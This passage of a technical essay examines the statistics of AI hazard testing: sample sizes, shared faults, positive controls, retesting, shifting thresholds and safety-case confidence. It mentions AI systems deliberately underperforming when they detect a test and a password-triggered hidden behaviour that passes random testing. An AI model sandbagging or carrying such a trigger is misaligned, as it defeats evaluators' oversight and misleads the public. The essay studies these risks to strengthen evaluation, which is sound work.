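|---|---|
| All 300 attempts are independent | 4.9% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 23% |
| About 9% of templates succeed 11% of the time, the rest never (also ρ = 0.1) | 34% |
| Effective sample size of 88 | 41% |
| All variants of a template give the same result (ρ = 1) | 89% |

Even with the same ρ, the number of templates needed to get back to the 5% level depends on how the successes are spread across templates. The evaluator needs 25 templates, or 625 attempts, under the beta-binomial model, but 34 templates if the successes are concentrated in a few of them, as in the third row.

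If ρ is 0.1, adding variants to the same 12 templates can never raise the effective sample size above 120. Using more templates with fewer variants each works better. One attempt on each of 299 independently drawn templates would restore the original calculation.

An evaluator also can't estimate ρ from a run with no successes, because it contains no information about whether successes cluster. The estimate has to come from another source, such as an easier version of the task or a more capable system. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary exact bound alongside one from a model that allows for clustering, but not an exact bound calculated from the effective sample size, which is usually not a whole number.

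Kaur's historical example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Testers used 328 held-out prompts, and in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per response is more relevant to users, who receive individual responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%, which includes the running example's 1% threshold. The card also describes one flagged prompt for which about half the responses were disrupted, the kind of clustering that ρ measures.

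In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, though reporting both would have taken little extra work. None of the results described the dependence between attempts.

Even independent attempts support claims only about the kind of task they come from. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to measure that. If an evaluator's templates all resemble one kind of attack, the bound applies only to that kind.

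### A fault that all the tests share

Berger's theorem holds however the ten tests depend on each other, but it requires each test to miss a hazard at most 5% of the time. A fault in the testing method can break that requirement in every domain at once. For example, the testers may connect the system's tools wrongly, give it poor instructions, or use an automatic grader that marks dangerous answers as harmless.

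Rubin points out that a Type I error rate covers only random error. It assumes that the design, data and analysis are sound, so a 5% level does not account for errors caused by a broken tool.

Suppose that with probability s the method has a fault that completely hides a capability. If there is no fault, the test misses a threshold-level capability with probability α, its stated level. The chance of a missed hazard is then

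s + (1 − s)α.

With s at 10% and α at 5%, this is 14.5%. Tightening α to 0.08%, the level the loss calculation gave for a bioweapons test, reduces it to 10.07%. More attempts cannot reduce it below 10%, because a system with broken tools will fail every attempt.

The problem is worse for systems with several capabilities. The table below assumes that the ten tests are independent apart from the shared fault, and that each capability is exactly at the threshold.

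| Capabilities the system has | False certification with no fault | With a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 14.5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 10.2% |
| Ten | about one in ten trillion | 10% |

The risk of a shared fault also limits the loss ratios for which a clean test result can justify deployment. Suppose a single domain has a 10% prior probability of hazard, or odds of 1 to 9. Even if the test always clears safe systems, a clean result can't reduce those odds below 1 to 90. An evaluator with a loss ratio of 100 should therefore not deploy on this evidence, no matter how long the test ran.

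The probability s is hard to know, but past cases suggest that it isn't negligible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. When another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

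A similar gap appeared on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic measured a score of 21% for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, while METR had earlier measured 51% for the same model. Anthropic used only some of the tasks, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. But Anthropic's next model scored only 24% in the company's own tests, so the testing method seems to have mattered far more than the change of model.

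In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't set upper bounds on capabilities, since no principled method shows that testers have elicited a system's full capabilities. That is right if the bound is meant to cover anything the system could ever do. For misuse, however, they accept that testers only have to elicit more capability than the attackers of concern could. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose these if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. A system may also underperform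 deliberately when it detects a test, and a larger sample would not correct for that.

### Positive controls

Evaluators can check their procedure by running it on a positive control, a reference system known to have the capability, just as chemists check a test for a poison on a sample known to contain it. If the procedure fails to find the capability in the control, then failing to find it in a new system is only weak evidence that the new system lacks it. Using a positive control also addresses Senn's objection that a trial showing equivalence can't show that it would have detected a difference.

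The evaluator needs to know how often the procedure raises an alarm when the capability is present and how often it does so when the capability is absent. Kaur compares the example red-team campaign from the discussion of trial numbers with one that has the same detection rate but raises more false alarms.

| Procedure | Alarm if the capability is present | Alarm if it is absent | A clean result divides the odds of hazard by |
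|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Non-discriminating | 90% | 85% | 1.5 |

The non-discriminating procedure flags almost every system, so it has the same 90% success rate against hazardous ones. But 10% of hazardous systems and 15% of acceptable ones pass, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a system is acceptable. Five independent clean results from this procedure divide the odds that a system is hazardous by about 7.6, which is less than one clean result from the discriminating procedure does. Kaur therefore argues that an attack's success rate is the wrong measure of its value as evidence.

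To measure the false alarm rate, evaluators need systems known to be acceptable, which may be harder to find than hazardous ones. If they can only put an upper limit on the rate, using that limit in the calculation is cautious, because it makes a clean result weaker evidence that the system is acceptable.

A positive control can also be too easy. Suppose a grader misses 90% of successful answers. A control system that succeeds half the time will have a recorded success in about 5% of attempts, so 299 attempts will almost certainly include at least one. A system at the 1% threshold will have a recorded success in only 0.1% of attempts, so it has a 74% chance of passing 299 attempts with none. The evaluator should use a control close to the threshold, or check that the recorded rate matches the control's known rate. Testing the grader alone takes less work: the evaluator can collect answers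 that experts have confirmed as successes and count how many the grader recognises.

If a fault hides a known fraction of successes, the evaluator can compensate by running more attempts, but no number of attempts can compensate for a fault that hides all of them. For example, if a grader misses half of all successes, a true success rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the test needs 598 attempts with no recorded success instead of 299.

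Positive controls are also subject to the same sample-size limits as the test itself. To conclude, at the 5% level, that a procedure misses fewer than 10% of capable systems, the evaluator has to detect the capability in all of 29 different control systems. Concluding that it misses fewer than 1% takes 299. With ten controls, all detected, the upper bound on the miss rate is still 26%. Repeated runs on one control can't replace additional systems, because they show only that the procedure works on that one.

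Since nobody is likely to build 299 realistic controls, the evaluator also needs to make shared faults less likely. A second team can test the system with its own tools, instructions and grader, and the evaluator can require a clean result from both teams. If each team has a 10% chance of a fault that hides the capability, and the faults are independent, both teams miss the capability 1% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the teams share a software library or a grading model. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in them.

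### Retesting and rescoring

Suppose a system at the 1% threshold fails its cyber test because one of the 299 attempts succeeds. The testers suspect bad luck and run the test again with new tasks. If they keep going until they get a clean run, and stop after five tries, the chance that the system passes is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

If a borderline system has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, and with no limit on retests it is certain to pass eventually. Retesting mostly helps borderline systems. If a system's true success rate on hazardous tasks is 2%, five tries give it only about a 1.2% chance of a test with no hazardous successes.

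Retesting makes a strict rule lenient, even if the test stays the same. An evaluator who planned to run the test once, and clear the domain only if that run was clean, instead clears it if any of five runs is clean. All five runs count towards the error rate, as on Mayo's view of selective reporting, because the public is exposed to whatever system passes the whole process.

Dropping tests has the same effect if several tests cover one domain. An evaluator who runs two independent cyber tests and keeps whichever one the system passes raises the chance of a missed hazard from 5% to nearly 10%. Dropping the only test in a domain is worse, because the system can then pass no matter how capable it is in that domain. If a test is unusable, the evaluator has to replace it or take the domain off the list.

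Some reruns are legitimate, for example when a server crashes halfway through. But people look harder for mistakes when they dislike the result. Suppose a test allows up to three successes in 773 attempts, and reviewers examine every success but none of the failures. If they wrongly discard a quarter of the successes, a system at the threshold passes about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

A test score depends partly on how testers handle disputed answers. In the change log of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 74.72% to 74.01% after a better detection method found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked all nine as wrong without rerunning them, and rechecked only the best-scoring configuration. For the multi-agent version, it found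 11 such answers and reran those problems with the leaked solutions removed, and the model still answered five correctly.

Both BrowseComp corrections went against the developer's commercial interest. But BrowseComp isn't a hazard test, and on a hazard test, lowering the score makes clearance easier. The five answers that survived the rerun are a reason not to count a disputed success as a failure automatically. Reviewers should recheck a random sample of failures as well as successes, preferably without knowing which answers would change the verdict. Until a rerun settles a disputed success, it is more cautious to keep counting it as a success.

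Published test results can also simply be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the numbers for one test in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published that May. The correction appears in a dated change log, but readers have no such record when a developer privately reruns a test before publication.

### Thresholds that change after testing

An evaluator can turn a failed test into a pass by raising the threshold, without collecting new data. Suppose the system succeeds once in 299 attempts, and the evaluator then decides that 2% is a more sensible threshold than 1%. One success in 299 is few enough to clear a 2% threshold at the 5% level. But a system whose true success rate is exactly 1% has about a 20% chance of succeeding at most once, so the error rate for the original claim has risen from 5% to about 20%.

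Developers often define their thresholds in words, which makes changes harder to assess. Until 26 May 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons covered models that could significantly help threat actors make and use such weapons. Under the new wording, which also appears in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" of a small number of world-leading specialists.

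Two days later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The policy's change log had called the new threshold a revision that would better track the threat. According to the extract in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the system card calls it a clarification of the original intent. In the same passage, Anthropic argues that its earlier reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one.

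Critics disagreed with that description. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the change raises the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross, because help of any other kind no longer counts.

The critics seem right about the wording, and Anthropic's argument doesn't resolve their objection. If the new threshold is harder to cross, any model below the old one is also below the new one. Readers need to know whether a model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. This matters more after Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. In that report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but judges that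 they don't meet the new threshold.

Readers can't calculate an error rate for a threshold that the developer may reword when it already has the results. The new wording doesn't prove that a model failed the old test or that Anthropic made the change to avoid a failure. The old phrase "significantly help" was vague, and a developer should be able to improve its threshold as it learns more about a threat.

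Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. In April it specified that AI would have to double the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just double researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Both revisions resolved an ambiguity by choosing the reading that is harder to meet. Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and in February it wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had met it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

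In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to modify its threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That might be sensible in a particular case, but as a general practice it would mean that a crossed threshold no longer reliably blocks anything.

A developer can make a threshold change much easier to trust by reporting the next few models' results against both the old and new thresholds. If every model passes both, the change had no effect on those releases. If a model passes only the new threshold, the developer has to justify the change.

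### Fixing the rules in advance

Pre-registration means recording the plan before anyone sees the results. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, how they will draw test items and the decision rule. For a hazard battery, the plan should also name the exact version of the system, the tools and the grader, and say how the developer will handle crashes, disputed answers and failures. The developer can file the full plan with a regulator and publish only the outline, since published test items could help attackers or end up in training data.

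A registered plan is useful only if someone compares it with what happened. Rubin describes how followers of Mayo's approach audit studies this way, looking for hidden retests and switched outcomes. To audit a battery of hazard tests similarly, an auditor would need logs of every run, including abandoned runs.

The main objection is that hazard tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise alarms too early. It added that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The same revision turned a threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that triggers further evaluation, because Anthropic no longer thought those capabilities required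 stronger safeguards.

An evaluator can add any number of unplanned tests at any time, as long as those tests can only block clearance, because they never make false certification more likely. A red team that has a new idea in the last week should try it. The registered battery is a minimum, and only removing or weakening part of it needs special justification.

The second worry, that a fixed test may be too strict, is more serious, because correcting such a test does make clearance easier. But a registered plan only has to hold for one evaluation, so the developer can write a new plan for each model, after learning from the last model and before testing the next. This lets the tests improve while preventing anyone from choosing a rule to suit the result.

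### Error budgets for repeated tests

An evaluator who expects to test more than once can split the 5% error rate between the tests. With five planned tests, each gets 1%, and the chance that a threshold-level system passes at least one is at most 5%. This is the Bonferroni correction again, applied to repeated tests in one domain.

If nobody knows how many tries there will be, the shares can shrink so that they never add up to more than the total. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use weights of this kind. The share for test number j is

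6 / (π²j²),

and these shares add up to exactly 1 however long the series continues. The next table applies them to the running example.

| Test in the series | Share of the 5% | Level for this test | Clean attempts needed per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 3.0% | 348 |
| 2nd | 15% | 0.76% | 486 |
| 3rd | 6.8% | 0.34% | 567 |
| 10th | 0.6% | 0.03% | 806 |

By the tenth test, the level is a hundred times stricter than at the first, but the run is only 2.3 times as long.

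Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator keep testing one system without fixing the number of tries in advance. They use an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null at fair odds. If the null is true, the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can clear the domain as soon as the e-value reaches 20. The running ratio in Wald's sequential test is an e-value.

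Unlike ordinary retesting until a pass, which discards the bad runs, this method carries the e-value over from one run to the next. With the rates from the Wald example, a run of 299 attempts with one success gives an e-value of about 1.5. A second run without any successes multiplies it by about 15, giving 22, which is enough to clear the domain. If the first run had two successes, the e-value would be about 0.15, and the system would need two more runs without successes.

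The method works as long as the system stays the same. But developers often respond to a failed test by changing the system, for example by training it to refuse the requests that exposed the problem. If they retest it on the same items, the system may pass because it has learned them. The simplest remedy is to draw new items and count the new test against the error budget.

Jawad and colleagues offer another remedy when fresh items are scarce. They study language models that act as guardrails by deciding which requests to block, and look for an instruction that keeps the rate of missed attacks below a set limit. Their null hypothesis is that the rate under a given instruction exceeds the limit, the same form as the hazard-present null. In the simpler version, they write all the candidate instructions first, apply a Bonferroni correction and pick the most useful one that passes.

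The more ambitious version rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, while a procedure called Guess-and-Check restricts what the search can learn from the protected data:

1. It calculates an upper bound on missed attacks from the training data. If this is already too high, it rejects the candidate without touching the protected data.
2. Otherwise it checks the bound against the protected data. If the training bound was the more cautious of the two, it releases only that bound.
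3. If the check fails, it releases a coarsely rounded estimate and charges the failure to the error budget. When the budget can no longer support a valid estimate, the search stops.

In experiments on four datasets, the selected instructions stayed within the target rate on separate test data. The method was developed for guardrails, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to hazard tests, where the developer can change the whole model and not just an instruction. Keeping the test items secret from the team that modifies the model follows the same principle.

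### Successive models

A developer who releases ten models, each after a battery at the 5% level, has up to a 40% chance of at least one false certification if all ten models are at the threshold and the tests are independent. Whether one error budget should cover the whole series depends on the claim. A safety case about one genuinely new model can use the full 5%. A regulator who licenses a developer to release models for a year, or who fears irreversible harm, has reason to set one budget for the series. In either case, a lightly modified copy of a model that has just failed should share the failed test's budget. Otherwise, a developer could turn retests into new releases by changing the version number.

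Some releases don't get a complete new set of hazard tests. Under the rule quoted in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* from 2025, a model needed new evaluations if it was notably more capable on automated tests (equivalent to four times the effective computing power) or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests.

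More recent decisions compare the new model with an existing one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond the company's most capable model, and in July 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that such an argument requires the new model to be no better on *any* relevant skill. Opus 4.8 had beaten the earlier model on two tests, one of evading DNA-order screening and one of predicting RNA behaviour, and Anthropic discounted both results.

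The objection has the same structure as the union null, because a dangerous improvement in even one skill defeats the comparison. Two better scores among many could easily be due to chance, but to dismiss them, an evaluator should show for each skill that the data rule out an improvement large enough to matter.

Small permitted differences can also accumulate. If each model may have a success rate up to 10% higher than its predecessor's, ten releases can multiply the original rate by 2.6. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference prevents this drift, but if the reference was wrongly cleared, the mistake carries over to all later models. Before relying on such a comparison, the evaluator should retest the reference model with current tools, because better scaffolding may reveal a capability the original test missed.

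## Reporting what a clean battery supports

Suppose the evaluator in the running example has avoided all of these problems. The rules were set before testing began, each test ran once, and the system succeeded on at most three of its 773 attempts in each domain. The evaluator can then report that a system with a true success rate of 1% or more on any of the ten proxy tasks would have passed this battery at most 5% of the time. This claim is narrower than saying that the system has no hazardous capability.

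That error rate doesn't cover hazards missing from the list, success rates below 1%, or kinds of attempts the testers never sampled. It also doesn't cover the same system with better tools or further training. A developer who wants to make a claim about any of these needs a separate argument for it.

### Hazards that nobody tested

An evaluator with ten domains on the list and tests for only nine of them can make an all-clear claim about nine at most.

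In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how large such gaps are in public benchmarks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that could contribute to large-scale risks. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by which of these each question tests. More than 100,000 questions tested for the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. The next table shows some of the least-covered capabilities. Its last column gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate for a system that failed every question.

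| Capability | Questions | Upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 | 16% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 9% |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | 45% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | None |
| Automated AI research | 0 | None |

Even these counts may overstate what the benchmarks cover. Prandi and colleagues count 844 questions towards the risk of losing control of an AI system, but 813 of them concern "misalignment with human intent", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. That knowledge has little to do with whether a system would resist being switched off.

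The six benchmarks are mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Developers also run their own hazard tests, which the study didn't examine, so it doesn't show that nobody tests for these hazards. The labels are also uncertain. Prandi and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of human experts on 597 questions and found good agreement. But if only 17 questions in the whole collection concern weapons, a random sample of 597 has about a 5% chance of containing one. The comparison therefore can't show whether Gemini recognises such questions. A hazard test without a positive control has the same weakness. Even if Gemini missed nine out of ten, though, the true number would be 170, well short of the 299 clean attempts that a 1% threshold requires.

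Adding domains helps only with hazards that someone has thought of. For example, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might spot biological threats that human experts miss. They expect this problem to grow as systems become more capable.

### Why testing can't show "never"

A developer may want to claim that the system *never* does something, whatever the input. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, no feasible number of tests is enough to establish a rule-like claim of this kind.

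To sketch their proof, suppose that every input is a string of 40 ones and zeros, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. The system's response to each input is either harmful or harmless. An evaluator wants to estimate, to within 500,000, how many inputs get harmful responses. The evaluator can try any inputs but can't look inside the system.

1. Consider two systems. One is harmless on every input. The other is harmful on a single unbroken block of 1,000,001 inputs, at a random position, and harmless everywhere else.
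2. The evaluator tries 270,000 inputs. The chance that any of them falls in the harmful block is at most 270,000 × 1,000,001 / 2⁴⁰, or just under 25%.
3. At least 75% of the time, then, the second system looks exactly like the first, and the evaluator has to give the same estimate for both.
4. No estimate is within 500,000 of both zero and 1,000,001. If the two systems are equally likely, the evaluator is wrong at least 37.5% of the time.

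More generally, let T be the number of tries, M the permitted error in the count and n the length of the input. If

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4,

no evaluator can reach a two-thirds chance of a good enough estimate for every system. Choosing each input in light of earlier results doesn't help, because until an input hits the block, all the results are the same.

The second system is simple to build because it only has to check whether the input, read as a number, lies between two limits, which a very small circuit can do. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for Boolean circuits of limited size, and the evaluator can fail even with more tries than the number of bits needed to describe the whole circuit.

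The theorem assumes that the evaluator can't inspect the system and needs a method that works for every circuit in the class. Testing can do much better if the evaluator knows more about the possible faults. For example, the evaluator might know that the system computes a parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random inputs would miss an error only about one time in a thousand. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to neural networks but haven't proved it.

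The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on which prompts trigger a system's hazardous behaviour. A system trained to help only users who supply a secret password is very similar to the one with the hidden block. An ordinary ability to write attack code would probably show up on many different prompts, so random testing should find it.

The theorem is consistent with the one-sided test used for each domain. For T tries, the theorem applies when the harmful share of inputs is at most about 1/(4T), while the rule of three excludes shares above about 3/T. With 299 tries, these limits are about 0.08% and 1%. In the 40-bit example, the hidden block is less than a millionth of all inputs. A system that contained it would easily and correctly pass a test with a 1% threshold, even though someone who knew the password could make it do harm every time.

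### From the test's mix of tasks to the attacker's

A threshold of 1% also refers only to the kinds of attempts that the test samples. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no upper bound on the rate of harm after release. The harmful behaviour could occur only on a kind of request that testers almost never sample but that makes up nearly all of what attackers send.

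The evaluator can link the success rate in the test to the success rate for attackers by stating an explicit assumption. Suppose attackers make no kind of request more than ten times as often as it appears in the test. Their success rate is then at most ten times the test rate, so an upper bound of 1% on the test rate becomes 10% for attackers. To keep the attackers' bound at 1%, the evaluator needs a test bound of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean attempts instead of 299. The factor of ten is a guess, but a reviewer who knows how attackers work can challenge it.

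Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system might fail at a whole task today while being partly competent at each step. It could then acquire what it lacks from material in a user's prompt, further training or new tools.

For misuse, they accept that testers only need to outdo the attackers. That standard isn't enough for a system that pursues its own goals, because the system might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out. Training it on demonstrations can't reliably reveal superhuman abilities either, since nobody has examples of them to train it on.

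A developer should therefore say which tools, training and computing budget a clean result covers, and retest when attackers can plausibly do better.

### How a safety case can carry the remaining doubt

A safety case has to combine the error rate with doubts that no test measures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries out one method, Assurance 2.0, on the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and look for objections to it. They then assign a probability to each basic claim and combine the probabilities into an overall confidence.

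Barrett and colleagues chose the part about untested hazards. Nobody can test a system for types of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on noticing new attacks after release and taking the system offline within seven days. This breaks down into three claims, each with its own evidence. They made up the following probabilities to illustrate the method.

| Claim | Confidence in the claim, given the evidence | Confidence in where the evidence came from |
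|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A seventh probability covers whether the three claims together establish the seven-day limit. Barrett and colleagues combine all seven probabilities in two ways. Multiplying them gives an overall confidence of about 0.2. The other method adds up the doubts, each of which is 1 minus a probability. The six doubts in the table already add up to 1.3, so the guaranteed confidence is zero.

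Adding doubts uses the union bound, which also underlies the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the separate doubts. Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independent claims, but only multiplication needs that assumption. If nothing is known about how the seven claims are related, the overall confidence could be anywhere from zero to 0.6, the confidence in the weakest claim.

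For 95% confidence overall, each of the seven probabilities has to be about 99.3%, whichever method is used. The union bound divides the 5% of doubt by seven, which leaves about 0.7% for each. Barrett and colleagues think probabilities this high would be extremely hard to reach, and the seven together are only a small part of a full safety case.

The figure measures how well the argument supports its conclusion. A low figure doesn't mean that harm is likely, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is poor.

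### The doubts in the running example

The same method works for a clean battery. In the earlier calculation with a 10% prior for each of ten domains, about 6% of the systems that passed had at least one hazard. The sum of doubts should include that 6% rather than the 5% error level, because the safety case depends on the probability that the claim is false given the results.

The probabilities of the other doubts also have to reflect the results. Suppose there was a 1% chance before testing that a shared fault would make any system pass. In this example, only about 13% of systems pass sound tests, so a clean battery is some evidence of a fault and raises its probability from 1% to about 7%. The last two figures in the table are assumptions.

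| Doubt after a clean battery | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sound tests missed a listed capability by chance | 6% |
| A shared fault made the system pass | 7% |
| A proxy task was harder than the real task | 5% |
| The list leaves out a major hazard | 5% |

The all-clear claim depends on the top two rows, so confidence in it is at least 87%. Confidence that the system has no hazardous capability of any kind depends on all four rows and is at least 77%. Stricter tests that cut the doubt in the first row to 1% would raise that only to 82%. At that point, the evaluator would do better to spend money on checking the tools and proxy tasks than on more attempts.

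Confidence can also rise if different kinds of evidence support the same claim. For instance, the developer might show that it removed dangerous biology texts from the training data. If the tests have a 10% chance of being wrong about the biology claim, the training records have a 20% chance, and these errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 2%. A shared mistake, such as a wrong idea of which knowledge is dangerous, would make the true chance higher.

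*Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives a broader reason to want this sort of evidence. It criticises AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because its developer found no problem just before release. It argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the case. This is a good criticism of all-clear claims, since evidence about training can bear on prompts that nobody tested. But training records can't replace the tests, because a system may work out something that was missing from its data.

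### Whether to put numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues report that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, advise using these numbers mainly for less critical systems and say that reliable absolute figures may often be unattainable. The method also penalises thoroughness, because a team that identifies another necessary assumption and admits some doubt about it gets a lower score than a team that never noticed it. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the figures to compensate, but those adjustments are subjective too.

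Barrett and colleagues, however, argue that the exercise shows developers which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. In their example, resolving a doubt about the monitoring would raise that claim's probability from 0.6 to 0.85 and the overall confidence by about 42%. Resolving a doubt about taking the system offline would raise that claim's probability from 0.8 to 0.9 and the overall confidence by only 12.5%, so the developer should probably work on the monitoring first. That advice would hold even with fairly large errors in the other figures, because they affect both options equally.

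To make the estimates more reproducible, they propose a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates and revises them over several rounds, with language models playing all the experts. This could help others check how a developer arrived at a number. It wouldn't make the number accurate, and models trained on similar text may well have the same blind spots.

The numbers seem most useful for ranking doubts and for showing when a target is unrealistic. They are a weak basis for a release rule, since a developer who needs 95% can usually find a reason to write 0.99 instead of 0.97. But if the developer leaves them out, the 5% error level may be the only figure in the safety case, and readers will tend to mistake it for the total doubt. A developer who doesn't want to estimate the other doubts should at least list them beside the error level.

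### How developers word their findings

Anthropic words its findings in several ways in its recent system cards. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. Anthropic writes that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse, again "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

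This wording fits the hazard-present null well, because the developer keeps assuming that the capability is present and relies on safeguards rather than the model's inability. The developer can't falsely certify the model in that domain because it isn't certifying it there. The wording alone doesn't show whether the tests found the capability or merely failed to exclude it, so the developer should state which in the safety case.

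Findings that a model is *below* a threshold need more support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, concludes that the model doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Disclosing the drop in confidence is useful, but readers can't tell whether the company's confidence fell from 99% to 95% or from 80% to 55%.

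Anthropic judges Claude Sonnet 5 to be below its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Like Anthropic's other comparisons between models, this one depends on how sound the finding for the reference model, Mythos 5, is and how wide a range of skills the tests cover. Anthropic also says, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 gives less capable actors limited help with chemical and biological weapons.

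Outsiders have begun to examine the evidence for these judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion that this model couldn't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon, and notes that the conclusion depends on labour-intensive tests. It adds that the newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dates from the Opus 4.8 system card in May 2026. Tests with human participants may be more realistic, but they are expensive and so tend to be small. Even the wet-laboratory trial of novices was too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate.

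In these summary findings, Anthropic expresses its uncertainty in words and gives no error rate for the whole battery. Kaur reviewed nine public documents and found that developers rarely publish the exact counts readers would need to calculate one.

### What reporting standards ask for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests, which they developed in consultation with 23 experts. The checklist has 28 questions, some of which are alternatives that depend on how a test was graded. Many would help a reader assess a clean result:

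- How many items did the test have, and how many times did the evaluators run it?
- How uncertain is the score?
- Which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability?
- Which version of the model did they test, with which safeguards, and how hard did they try to bring out its abilities?
- What would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, and did they register this in advance?
- Did anyone disagree about what the results meant?

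A report can earn partial or full credit on each question. If an answer would help an attacker, the developer can give the details to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test could score well.

The checklist has no question about the chance of error across several tests, though a developer could state the battery's error rate when answering the question about how the evidence supports the overall conclusion about risk. Kaur's reporting template has the same gap. It has 22 fields, including the number of trials, the number of harmful outputs and the detection rate on a positive control, but evaluators fill it in separately for each category of harm. A reader who collected ten completed templates still could not tell whether the developer required all ten tests to pass, or whether it had left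 out an eleventh.

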